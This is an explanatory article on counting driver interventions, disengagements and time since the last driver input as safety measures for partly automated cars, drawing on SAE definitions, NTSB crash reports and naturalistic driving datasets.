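# Driver interventions and time since the last driver interaction as safety measures for partly automated vehicles

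## What driver interventions are and why they are recorded

A driver intervention is any action by the driver of a partly automated vehicle that changes or ends what the automation is doing. The driver can intervene by steering, pressing the brake or accelerator, or using the button or stalk that cancels the system. Many new cars, and the prototypes of driverless cars that companies test on public roads, have software that steers and controls speed while a human watches and steps in when needed. The vehicle's computers can store each intervention and when it happened.

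That record provides two safety measures. The first is the number of interventions per mile or hour driven with the automation on, which gives some indication of how often the automation needs help. The second is the time since the driver last used the controls, which can suggest whether the driver is still supervising.

### Who does what at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineers' association SAE International. It divides driving automation into six levels according to who performs which part of the driving. The levels apply to individual features, not whole cars, so one car may offer a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 2 highway assistant, and runs at Level 0 when the driver has switched these features off.

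| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the automation cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who stands ready |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System, within set conditions |
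| 5, full automation | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

A Level 2 feature usually combines two older ones, adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and keeps a gap behind slower traffic, and lane centering steers to keep the car between the painted lines. Ford's BlueCruise combines the two. Its workings are unusually well documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined two crashes that killed three people in early 2024 for its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On certain mapped highways, a BlueCruise driver may let go of the wheel. The driver must still do what SAE International calls supervising, which means monitoring how the feature performs, responding when it does something inappropriate,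 and doing any part of the driving that it doesn't do.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. The NTSB reports that Ford chose this because sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped cars, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford's representatives told the investigators that they would not expect the current generation of it to act on a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The driver therefore has to brake for a car stopped in the lane ahead, possibly without any warning. The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that, as a general rule, nothing requires a Level 2 system to warn its driver of trouble, and the driver is responsible for noticing it.

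At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within its set conditions. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise, but must respond when the system signals for help. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it. A Level 2 driver who stops supervising until an alert sounds is treating the car as a Level 3 system, which it was not designed to be.

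A prototype robotaxi designed for Level 4 but carrying a trained test driver looks from the outside much like a Level 2 car. In both, a person watches the automation and is supposed to intervene when it goes wrong. Koopman remarks that the difference is essentially the manufacturer's intention. He objects to this because a company can call its robotaxi Level 2 and so avoid state laws that start at Level 3. SAE International agrees that the level expresses the designer's intention, but concludes that a feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even with a test driver on board.

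The meaning of an intervention depends on what the developer intended the software to do. The developer of a Level 4 prototype intends it to drive without help, so each time the test driver had to step in, the software fell short of its design. In a Level 2 car, some interventions are a normal part of the driver's job. SAE International does not class a momentary lapse of a Level 2 feature as a system failure if the lapse comes from the feature's inherent limits. A BlueCruise driver who brakes at 70 mph for a stopped car is doing what the design leaves to the driver, whereas the same braking in a Level 4 prototype would point to a fault.

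### One short drive

A hypothetical trip helps define the remaining terms. A driver joins a highway, switches on a Level 2 system and travels at 60 mph.

Six minutes later a truck is merging from the right, and the driver presses the accelerator for a few seconds to get ahead of it. The car speeds up and the system stays on. This type of intervention is an *override*, a driver input that takes precedence over the automation's command, whether or not the system then switches off. According to *Autopilot Features*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, pressing the accelerator temporarily overrides the set cruising speed, and cancelling is a separate action. In a Jaguar cruise control, an override message stays on the display until the driver releases the pedal, and automatic control then resumes.

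At minute 14 another car cuts in, the driver brakes, and the system switches off. The braking is again an intervention and an override, but it also causes a *disengagement*, meaning that the automation goes from on to off, whether the driver or the system starts the change. Ford lists the brake pedal and two buttons as the three ways to switch BlueCruise off. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, tested models from Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, and braking ended the automatic steering in all five. The effect of turning the wheel varies more. It switched off the automatic steering in the Tesla, but BlueCruise in hands-free mode stays on when the driver steers, as long as the car keeps to its lane. The same steering movement can therefore cause a disengagement in one make and only an override in another, and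 this difference is separate from how firm a touch must register in the car's signals before it is counted.

The driver switches the system back on at minute 15. At minute 27 the lane lines disappear at some roadworks, and the system issues a *takeover request*, sounding a chime and displaying a dashboard message to take control. The driver steers around the first cones, and two seconds later the system switches itself off. The log now contains one takeover request, one more intervention, and a disengagement that the system started.

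The standard calls such a signal a "request to intervene" and reserves the term for Level 3. Russell and colleagues also used it for Level 2 cars, because there too the driver must step in where the automation stops. They distinguished it from a prompt, which tells the driver to do something, such as putting a hand on the wheel, while the automatic steering remains engaged. In practice the difference is small. In four of their five models, the car issued the request because it could not detect hands on the wheel, not because it had met a situation its software couldn't handle. A count of takeover requests from such cars may therefore reflect where drivers keep their hands more than what the automation can handle.

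### Two figures from one log

On the invented trip, the automation was on for 26 minutes, or 26 miles at 60 mph. Those miles are the *exposure*, the distance or time over which one counts events. Three interventions in 26 miles is a rate of 11.5 per 100 miles. Counting only the disengagements in the same log gives two events, or 7.7 per 100 miles.

The second measure, *time since last interaction*, is a timer that resets to zero whenever the driver does something the chosen definition counts as an interaction. At minute 13 of the trip, it is at seven minutes if pressing the accelerator counts, but at 13 minutes if only switching the system on or off counts.

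A driver intervenes only when there is a reason to act and the driver notices it. A low rate of interventions is therefore not proof of good automation, nor is a short time since the last interaction proof of an alert driver.

Koopman compares two hypothetical cars. The first stops by itself at only half of all stop signs, so its driver does not trust it and is ready to brake at every one. The second has stopped at 999 signs in a row, and hardly any driver would be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. Its log would look excellent up to that point, although its driver would have stopped watching for stop signs long before.

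Russell and colleagues lent ten instrumented cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each and found that drivers did other things at the wheel about as often with the automation on as with it off. But all of the cars dated from 2015 to 2017 and needed frequent intervention. According to Koopman, frequent intervention keeps a supervisor alert, so the result does not carry over to a system that rarely errs.

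A long time without driver input is also hard to interpret, because an attentive driver of a hands-free car has nothing to do on an empty, straight road. Many cars therefore add a driver monitoring system, which estimates attention more directly, usually from gaze direction, head position or hands on the wheel. These systems can still miss distraction. The one in BlueCruise treats a driver as distracted after more than five seconds of looking away continuously, but the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road restarted the count.

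### Why crashes are not enough

One reason to record events other than crashes is that crashes are rare. Russell and colleagues observed drivers over 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both automatic steering and automatic speed control on. The drivers had five crashes, none with injuries or visible damage, and 66 near-crashes. Only one crash involved both features. The driver had tried to enter a buses-only lane and struck the toll gate at low speed, after braking and so overriding the automation. The researchers found no statistical relationship between the use of the features and the combined rate of crashes and near-crashes, but with 71 events to divide among the different states of the automation, probably only a large difference would have been detectable.

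Five crashes in 216,585 miles is about one in 43,000. If a developer drives 10,000 miles with a new version of the software, and crashes occur at random at that rate, the chance of having no crash is about 79 percent. If the new version is twice as dangerous, the chance is still about 63 percent, so a crash-free record is almost no evidence of whether the new version is more dangerous. At the study's rate, the same 10,000 miles would include about three near-crashes. Interventions of all kinds are even more common, which is much of their appeal as a safety measure.

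Crashes also come too late, because waiting for one means waiting until the software and the human fail at the same moment. A test driver is on board to prevent crashes, and when supervision works, a software mistake leaves an intervention in the log and causes no damage. Both software and human failed in the two cases that the NTSB investigated. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, a Ford in hands-free mode ran into stationary cars at over 70 mph, moments after another driver ahead had swerved around them. The investigators attributed both drivers' failure to respond to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol. Neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before the impact, so the intervention count for those last seconds is zero, the same as for a stretch of road where nothing went wrong.

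### Who keeps the logs

Manufacturers collect data from customers' cars to learn how people use a feature and where it falls short. The Fords in the two crashes could store some crash data and limited data on driver assistance, and could send data to the company wirelessly if the owner had agreed. Manufacturers also need to learn of crashes so they can report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The NTSB found Ford's programs inadequate for this because they did not transmit even airbag deployment, a clear sign of a crash.

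A company with a test fleet uses the same kind of record to find faults to repair. Its engineers want to know what the software was about to do when the test driver stepped in, and whether it would have ended badly. The company may also have to report disengagements to a regulator, as in California, where the law defines the term more narrowly than the engineers do.

Researchers want to understand the driver's behavior, which data from the controls alone capture poorly. Russell and colleagues recorded speed, pedals, lane position and turn signals, along with continuous video of the road, the instrument panel and the driver's face, hands and feet. In 118 of the 449 takeover requests that they sampled, the driver's hands were off the wheel. These drivers reacted after 0.94 seconds on average, but a few took much longer or did nothing. The video showed that those few were looking at the road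 and deliberately testing how long the car would carry on, often while explaining it to a passenger. Data from the controls alone would have suggested that they were inattentive.

Crash investigators need the log to establish whether the automation was on, what warnings it gave, and what the driver did and when. No federal rule requires manufacturers to record all of this for partial automation. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with such systems to store, among other things, when the system was available and engaged, when the driver tried and failed to engage it, which alerts the driver received, and which faults occurred. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, the Ford was traveling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It had an optional cruise-control mode that adjusts speed to the posted limit, but none of the car's recorders was designed to store whether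 that mode was on.

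## Detecting an intervention in the vehicle's signals

A driver's intervention appears in the vehicle's signals as a change in, for example, steering wheel torque, pedal position or the state of the automation. Counting interventions requires rules for identifying them from these signals. Different rules can give different counts for the same drive, so a count is of little use without the rules behind it.

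### Which signals to log

Seven signals cover nearly every way in which a driver can intervene.

| Signal | What it shows | What it can be confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | How hard the driver twists the wheel | A resting hand, or a bump in the road |
| Steering angle | How far and how fast the wheel turns | Steering by the automation |
| Brake pedal | Whether the driver is braking | Braking by the automation |
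| Accelerator position | Whether the driver wants more speed | Acceleration by the automation |
| Cancel button or stalk | A deliberate switch-off | A switch-off by the system, if the log omits the button |
| Automation state | Whether steering and speed control are on | A brief dropout in the signal |
| Alerts | What the car displayed or sounded, and when | A prompt that does not ask the driver to take over |

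The log has to record the driver's input separately from the automation's. When the automation brakes, the car slows and its brake lights turn on, just as when the driver brakes, so only a signal from the pedal itself can show that the driver braked.

The automation state needs two entries, because automatic steering and speed control can be on separately. In *BATON*, a dataset of 781 recorded trips by 173 drivers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only one of the two was on during 16.3 percent of the driving time they analyzed. They treat the automation as on whenever either feature is on. If braking ends a car's speed control but leaves its automatic steering running, the automation is still on by their rule, but a rule that requires both features would record a disengagement.

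The recorder in BATON stores the car's control signals 100 times a second, and the radar and driver-monitoring signals 20 times a second. It timestamps them all from a single clock, so nobody has to align them afterwards. If the signals came from two clocks that differed by even a fifth of a second, a brake press that caused a disengagement could appear to come after it. Ten readings a second are enough to count most interventions, but not to order events less than a tenth of a second apart.

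Researchers can get these signals without the manufacturer's help. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers and 2,585 drives. The recordings come from openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that runs on a small device behind the windshield. The device reads the Controller Area Network, the wiring over which a car's computers exchange messages. It can drive the car itself or only record while the factory system drives, as it did in about two-thirds of the clips. Each clip contains road video and up to 100 readings a second, from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after. In ADAS-TO, "takeover" means disengagement.

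BATON comes from the same kind of device. Its makers decoded the cars' messages with definitions that comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, publishes for many models. Wang and Zhou point out that the available signals and their meanings still depend on the vehicle.

### Telling a deliberate input from a resting hand

A button press is an unambiguous sign of intervention, and a pedal press is nearly as clear. Steering interventions are harder to detect because drivers rest their hands on the wheel and the road shakes it. The torque sensor sits between the steering wheel and the rack, the bar that turns the front wheels, and measures any twist between the two. A hand hanging from one side of the wheel produces a small, steady torque. A pothole can produce a brief torque even when nobody is touching the wheel, because the rack jerks and the heavy steering wheel lags behind it.

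The usual remedy is to combine a threshold with a minimum time. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used such a rule in a driving simulator, where 24 participants had to correct automation that steered toward a motorcycle without warning. In one of their two designs, the automation reduced its steering to zero when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton-meters, and began steering again only after the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than one second.

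The one-second wait prevents double counting. For example, a driver might pull the wheel for half a second, relax for 0.3 seconds while shifting grip, and pull again. The threshold alone would count this as two interventions instead of one.

A torque of 0.2 newton-meters is very small, about what a 100-gram weight produces when hung from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. A threshold this low may be adequate in a fixed simulator, but in a real car a relaxed hand would often exceed it. A much higher one would miss a light but deliberate correction.

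Engineers have therefore tried to remove the road's contribution before applying a threshold. Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues estimate the driver's own torque using a mathematical model and the sensors already in electric power steering, then apply a threshold and a transition time. A patent application, *Methods And Apparatus To Control A Torque Threshold For Hands On/off Detection*, describes a threshold that changes with the speed and direction of the steering rack's movement. Both methods are meant to detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, which isn't enough to establish an intervention because a driver can hold the wheel without correcting the automation.

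In ADAS-TO, Wang and Zhou count the driver as steering when the log contains a press on the wheel, detected from torque, and the wheel is turning faster than 2 degrees per second. They need both conditions because a press alone would include some hands that are only resting on the wheel, and movement alone would include every bend that the automation steers through. The rule still misses a driver who holds the wheel still to stop the automation from turning it. It can also wrongly count a heavy hand resting on the wheel as steering while the automation takes a bend.

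Whether a steering movement exceeds the limit of 2 degrees per second depends on how one calculates the turning rate. If a sensor reports the angle in steps of 0.1 degree, a change of one step between readings a hundredth of a second apart gives a rate of 10 degrees per second, which is above the limit although the wheel has hardly moved. In a log with ten readings a second, the same change gives 1 degree per second, which is below it. Averaging over a few tenths of a second removes most of this difference.

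### Merging repeated transitions

The automation's status signal may change several times during what a person would call one event. It can drop out for a few readings while the system keeps driving, or a driver can brake, switch the system back on and brake again for the same slow truck. If every change were counted, the total would depend partly on signal dropouts and partly on how quickly the driver switched the system back on.

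For an earlier version of ADAS-TO, Wang, Xu and colleagues (*ADAS-TO*, 2026) counted a disengagement only if the automation had been on for at least one second and then stayed off for at least one second. They ignored interruptions shorter than half a second. BATON's rules are slightly stricter. A new state must last one second, a stretch of automated driving must last at least two, and disengagements must be at least two seconds apart.

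Such rules can change the total considerably. In the BATON signals, merging reduced the number of switches from on to off by about a fifth, from 2,224 to 1,793.

Some of the 431 deleted transitions may have been real interventions. A driver who switches the system off for 0.8 seconds, sees that the lane is clear and switches it on again has intervened, but a one-second minimum deletes the event. A longer minimum removes more noise but also more real interventions. It is therefore worth repeating the count with a shorter and a longer minimum and, if the total changes a lot, checking a sample of the short transitions on video.

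Related driver inputs also need to be merged. If a driver taps the brake three times within two seconds in response to the same car ahead, the taps are best treated as one intervention. Its recorded time should be that of the first tap, because that is when the driver began to act.

### First input and disengagement

In most cars the driver's braking is what switches the automation off, so the foot reaches the pedal while the system is still on. A system that switches itself off may do so before the driver has touched anything. A log therefore needs one time for the driver's first input and another for the disengagement. Wang and Zhou define the lead time as the difference between them:

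lead time = time of disengagement − time of first driver input

If the driver presses the brake at 12.00 seconds and the automation switches off at 12.12, the lead time is 0.12 seconds. If the system switches itself off at 30.0 seconds and the driver first steers at 31.2, the lead time is −1.2 seconds, during which the automation is off and the driver has not yet responded. A log with only the time of disengagement would not distinguish the two cases.

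Wang and Zhou found that the driver's input came before the disengagement in 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering. The median lead time was 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 60 mph travels about seven feet. They calculated these figures from the 6,206 takeovers left after they removed turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs.

The result reflects the design of the cars as well as the behavior of the drivers. In cars where braking switches the system off, the pedal signal normally comes before disengagement, and the lead time is mostly the electronics' response time. In the other 34.4 percent, the driver braked or steered at or after disengagement. Some of these drivers may have pressed the cancel button first, and some of the systems may have switched themselves off.

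Slow sampling could also account for part of the 34.4 percent. Wang and colleagues had only ten readings a second for 61.7 percent of the clips in the earlier version of ADAS-TO. If the true lead time is 0.08 seconds and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, a reading falls between the driver's input and the disengagement four times in five, and the log shows a lead of 0.1 seconds. Otherwise both changes first appear in the same reading, so the recorded lead time is zero and the event counts as one in which the input did not come first. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that small differences between the two times depend partly on signal timing and processing. Their result is good evidence that the two times differ and that the gap is usually short, but a difference of a few hundredths of a second between two cars is weak evidence of a difference between their drivers.

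The order of the two events also matters for software meant to predict interventions. Wang and colleagues trained a program on BATON to estimate whether a disengagement would follow within three seconds. With the pedal and steering signals included, it scored 0.478, where 1 is perfect and chance would give 0.120. When they withheld those signals and ended the data at least one second before the driver's first input, the score fell to 0.056, against a chance level of 0.035, so nearly all of the program's success had come from recognizing drivers who were already braking or steering.

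Driver inputs close to a disengagement can help decide whether the driver or the system started it. In the earlier version of ADAS-TO, Wang and colleagues searched from 0.2 seconds before the disengagement to 0.5 seconds after it, and took the first input as the trigger. Braking came first in 39.6 percent of cases, steering in 25.3 percent and the accelerator in 13.5 percent, while several inputs appeared at once in 7.9 percent. The remaining 13.7 percent had no driver input in the window, and the researchers labeled them as disengagements by the system.

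In BATON, a search of the three seconds before each disengagement found a driver input in 92.5 percent of cases. A longer window finds more inputs, but some may be unrelated to the disengagement. Neither search included the cancel button. A driver who presses it and lets the car coast leaves no trace in the pedal or steering signals, so drivers probably caused some of the disengagements attributed to the system.

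Some cars record why automatic steering ended. According to Tessie's *APP_w025_LC_Steering_Override*, an entry in a third-party list of Tesla alerts, the car logs a specific code when the driver turns the wheel hard enough to cancel automatic steering, but shows the driver no message. Where such a code exists, it is better evidence of the cause than driver inputs recorded around the same time.

### Why the accelerator is different

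Pressing the accelerator temporarily overrides some systems, such as those in a Tesla or a Jaguar, but switches others off. Some systems probably stay on because a driver who speeds up to get past a merging truck usually wants the set speed back afterwards. Resuming automatically after braking could be dangerous, because the car might accelerate as soon as the driver released the pedal. There is also a case for switching off when the driver accelerates, because the cruise control may not slow the car for traffic ahead while the accelerator is pressed, and a driver who assumes that it will may not be ready to brake.

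The release notes for *openpilot v0.8.14* list a new setting that stops the accelerator from disengaging the system. The same press in the same car can be a disengagement or only an override, depending on the owner's choice. The recordings in the earlier version of ADAS-TO run from December 2019 to February 2026 and include openpilot versions from the 0.8 series onward, so they probably contain both behaviors, as well as those of the various factory systems.

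Wang and Zhou leave the accelerator out of the first-input time because its effect differs between platforms, but they still record it as part of the driver's response. If a driver presses the accelerator and then brakes, the lead time starts from the brake. A takeover in which the driver only accelerates has no lead time.

Leaving the accelerator out is reasonable for measuring lead times, but it would distort a count of interventions. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024) studied 47 vehicles and found that drivers overrode the automation mostly by braking or accelerating and rarely by steering. A count without the accelerator could therefore miss a large share of overrides. ADAS-TO can't be used to measure that share, because pressing the accelerator does not produce a clip if the system stays on.

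### The limits of a volunteer sample

ADAS-TO combines the researchers' own recordings with drives that volunteers contributed. For the earlier version, Wang and colleagues found volunteers through online forums and user groups for people with similar equipment. People who fit an extra driving computer to their car and share its recordings probably know more about driver assistance than the average owner. They may notice faults sooner, or they may let the system carry on longer to see what it does. The data do not show which tendency is stronger.

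In the earlier version, ten of the 327 drivers supplied 40.4 percent of the clips, while the median driver supplied 15 clips. The habits of those ten drivers and the electronics of their cars, which partly determine the lead time, therefore weigh heavily in any average across all clips. A fairer summary would calculate the median for each driver, then compare drivers. Most of the trips with a known location were in North America, so traffic elsewhere has little influence on the results.

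The clips also cover only 20 seconds around each disengagement. They can show how interventions appear in the signals, but because they leave out the driving in between, they can't be used to calculate how often drivers intervene per mile. BATON can be used for this because it contains whole trips, but it also relies on volunteers, and five of the 150 drivers in the analyzed part supplied 31 percent of the hours.

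### One log, three counts

The log below is invented. The automation is on at the start, and the three columns on the right show what would count under each definition. The merging rule ignores interruptions shorter than half a second.

| Time (min:s) | Driver input | Automation | Any input | Any disengagement | Driver-initiated disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:40.00 | Presses accelerator for 3 s | Stays on | 1 | | |
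| 4:12.00 | Presses brake | Still on | 1 | | |
| 4:12.12 | Keeps braking | Switches off | | 1 | 1 |
| 5:00.00 | Presses "on" button | Switches on | | | |
| 7:20.00 | Steers around debris | Stays on | 1 | | |
| 9:05.00 | None | Signal changes to off | | | |
| 9:05.30 | None | Signal changes to on | | | |
| 11:15.00 | Presses cancel button | Switches off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12:00.00 | Presses "on" button | Switches on | | | |
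| 14:34.00 | None | Switches off, 4 s after a takeover request | | 1 | |
| Total | | | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The same 15 minutes contain four interventions, three disengagements or two driver-initiated disengagements, depending on which is counted. The braking at 4:12 occupies two rows but is one intervention, with a lead time of 0.12 seconds. Pressing the "on" button does not count as an input here because the driver has no automation to change or end at that moment.

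Small changes to the rules alter these totals again. Without merging, the dropout at 9:05 would raise the number of disengagements to four. If the log did not include the cancel button, the event at 11:15 would look like a disengagement by the system, leaving three inputs and only one driver-initiated disengagement.

The last row has a zero under "any input", although it is the only case in which the automation issued a takeover request. The driver must have taken the wheel soon afterwards, but the automation was already off by then, so the steering counted as ordinary driving. Including such cases requires an extra rule, such as counting the first input after a takeover request even if the system has already switched off.

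Published studies differ in the same way. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that used the same archive of everyday driving from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One extracted 739 driver-initiated takeovers by eight Cadillac drivers and eight Tesla drivers. The other extracted 428 complete disengagements among 14 Cadillac drivers, including those the system started. Because the definitions and the drivers both differ, the totals do not show which group intervened more often.

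## Sorting interventions by cause and danger

Drivers intervene when the automation is about to do something dangerous, but also to turn at a junction, change lanes, stop at a red light or go a little faster. In the 47 Subarus studied in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, the automation switched off 20,043 times. The cars had no crashes and nine near-crashes. In all nine, the automation had been off for at least seven seconds or had not been on during the trip, so few if any of the 20,043 events can have been emergencies.

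To find the interventions that matter for safety, analysts remove planned maneuvers, separate disengagements started by the system from those started by the driver, determine the cause from video, and then grade the danger.

### Removing planned maneuvers

A planned maneuver is one the driver would have made no matter how well the automation was driving, such as taking a highway exit. Planned maneuvers made up 60 percent of the 16,446 disengagements in ADAS-TO. Wang and Zhou labeled 4,192 of them as turns, 3,090 as stops for lights or signs and 2,581 as lane changes, and set aside another 254 as atypical or unclear.

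Software first flagged likely maneuvers using steering, speed, turn signals and road curvature. Before keeping any event for analysis, reviewers watched its full 20-second video alongside the car's recorded signals. They did not count a turn signal alone as a lane change, or a small steering correction in a gradual bend as a turn. They kept events in which the car was slowing behind another vehicle and dropped those in which it was slowing for a red light. The final set contained 6,206 events, all from continued lane keeping or car following.

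Whether an intervention counts as planned depends on what the system is designed to do. If the driver of a prototype robotaxi brakes for a red light, the software may have been about to run it, and a filter that discarded the event would hide a serious fault. Wang and Zhou also excluded interventions at roundabouts, speed humps and lane shifts at roadworks, where some drivers may have taken over because the automation was performing badly. Labelling such events is safer than deleting them, because someone with a different question may need them.

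The filter also keeps many interventions that reflect personal preference. A driver who dislikes a long gap to the car ahead may press the accelerator although nothing is wrong, and even the video may not show why.

### Who ended the automation

*Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* separates drivers' actions from the system's by looking at the seconds before each deactivation. The researchers called a deactivation driver-initiated if the driver had braked, or steered by more than 3.5 degrees, in the last three seconds. They called it an override if the driver had accelerated, or steered by that amount, in the last two. They attributed it to the system if the driver had done none of these things and the car had issued a warning within five seconds or been standing still.

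By these rules, acceleration preceded 14,027 deactivations (70 percent), braking preceded 3,316 (17 percent), and steering preceded none. The timing does not prove the cause, because if a driver speeds up and then presses the cancel button, the deactivation is counted among the 14,027 even though the button ended the automation.

The zero for steering looks suspicious and may reflect how the cars reported steering more than what the drivers did. A steering wheel often turns by more than 3.5 degrees in bends and lane changes, and there was probably a bend within ten seconds after about half of the deactivations. Even if the zero is wrong, steering alone cannot have caused more than about a quarter of the deactivations, because drivers had braked or accelerated in the two seconds before about 77 percent of them.

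That leaves 4,575 deactivations with no braking, steering or accelerating in the last two seconds. The car had issued a warning in 1,108 of these, so the system was the likely source. Another 2,771 had no warning, and the researchers had no warning data for the remaining 696. As in ADAS-TO, unrecorded presses of the cancel button probably explain some of these. Attributing all 4,575 to the system would make its share about four times as large as the warnings support.

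Warnings and driver inputs also overlap. The cars issued a warning near the time of 3,150 deactivations, but in about two-thirds of these the driver had also braked or accelerated. If a car sounds an alert and the driver then brakes, labeling the event only "driver" or "system" loses information, so it is better to store the warning and the input separately.

A coarser scheme comes from Rao and Forkenbrock (2021), in *Classification of Level 2 Driving Events Observed on Public Roads*, a NHTSA report on three Level 2 vehicles. They recorded video, which the drivers annotated, and sorted the notable events into three types:

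- **Type I:** the vehicle ended its Level 2 operation and gave full control back to the driver.
- **Type II:** the system stayed on, but the situation met the report's criteria for a notable event.
- **Type III:** the driver overrode the system to disengage it, or the system brought the car back into its lane after drifting out unintentionally.

Type II is useful because it records poor automated driving that the driver tolerated, which an intervention log omits. Type III is harder to use as a measure of interventions because it includes both driver takeovers and cases where the system corrects its own mistake. A rise in Type III events could mean that drivers are intervening more, or that the car is drifting more often and recovering on its own. The Virginia Tech rules separate the two, but they miss everything that happens while the automation stays on. Neither scheme measures how dangerous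 an event was.

### Coding the cause

The cause of an intervention is separate from who acted, though some schemes combine the two. The literature review in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* describes how Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted the disengagements of test vehicles. The categories were system failure (56.1 percent), "driver-initiated" (26.6 percent), road infrastructure (10 percent) and weather (0.8 percent), with construction zones and other road users making up the rest. A test driver who takes over in heavy rain fits both "driver-initiated" and "weather", so the percentages depend partly on which label the coder chooses.

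*Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements* (Chen et al., 2018) avoided this by classifying disengagements at two levels. According to the same review, a disengagement was passive if the automation detected a problem and asked the driver to take over, and active if the driver had to act because the automation had not detected one. Each group was then divided by cause, such as hardware, software, weather or precaution. Software accounted for 87.7 percent of the passive disengagements and 79.6 percent of the active ones. The software category is still too broad to help an engineer, who needs to know whether the software failed to detect something, mispredicted its behavior, or chose a bad response.

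Other schemes sort by the function that went wrong. AAA (2020), the US motoring association, had test drivers log events over about 4,000 miles, and 73 percent of the 521 events involved lane keeping. That shows where the cars of the time had most trouble, but not how dangerous the events were, because a lane-keeping event can be a drift of a few inches on an empty road or a car heading for a barrier.

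ISO's *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018) provides video reviewers with a common vocabulary for labeling safety-critical events across archives. Reviewers should be able to give an event several labels, because a cut-in and a late reaction by the automation can happen together. They also need an "unknown" label so that they do not have to guess.

An event with an alarming cause is not necessarily dangerous. In Russell and colleagues' study of 120 drivers, none of the cars' takeover requests was associated with a crash or near-crash.

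### Grading the danger

The simplest schemes grade events by what happened. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research organization TRL, has seven categories, including collision, near-collision, proximity conflict and violation of a road rule. It divides collisions into five levels, from a light contact that nobody reports to the police up to serious injury or death. Such a scheme works for crashes, but a driver who intervenes early may prevent a collision, leaving an event that fits none of the categories.

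For a car closing on the one ahead, two formulas give a finer grade:

time to collision (TTC) = gap ÷ closing speed

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

The required deceleration is the minimum braking the car needs to avoid hitting the car ahead, assuming that braking starts at once and the car ahead keeps its speed.

In an invented example, a car at 67 mph (30 meters per second) is 30 meters behind one at 45 mph (20 meters per second) when the driver touches the brake and the automation switches off. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the TTC is 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0 seconds and the required deceleration is 10² ÷ (2 × 30) = 1.7 m/s², which is gentle braking. For one second the driver presses too lightly to slow the car, then brakes at a steady 4 m/s².

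| Seconds after disengagement | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.6 | 14.7 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 0 | none | 0 |

The TTC keeps falling for more than half a second after the firm braking starts. Wang and Zhou show that, while the gap is closing, the TTC rises only if the car's deceleration relative to the car ahead exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is twice the required deceleration. One second after disengagement, the driver needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision but at more than 5 m/s² to make the TTC rise. Braking at 4 m/s² therefore prevents the crash, although the TTC continues to fall for a while.

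The grade therefore depends on when one measures TTC. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classifies simulated events by the lowest value of a version of TTC, as near-crashes (up to 0.5 seconds), high-risk scenarios (up to 1.0 second) or risk scenarios (up to 2.0 seconds). By these bands, the invented event's TTC of 3.0 seconds at disengagement would be too high for any category, but its minimum of 1.9 seconds would make it a risk scenario.

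Real takeovers follow a similar course. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum TTC was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average TTC was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A grade based on TTC at the moment of takeover would therefore usually understate how close the vehicles came to colliding.

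The 78.5 percent is not evidence that taking over makes driving more dangerous. These cases were all closing at disengagement, when TTC is normally falling, and the "after" period starts at that moment. A steadily falling TTC will be lower in the second period even if the driver reverses the fall at once. Among all 3,827 events with usable readings before and after, including those no longer closing, the share was 62.5 percent. Wang and Zhou note that their data cannot show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

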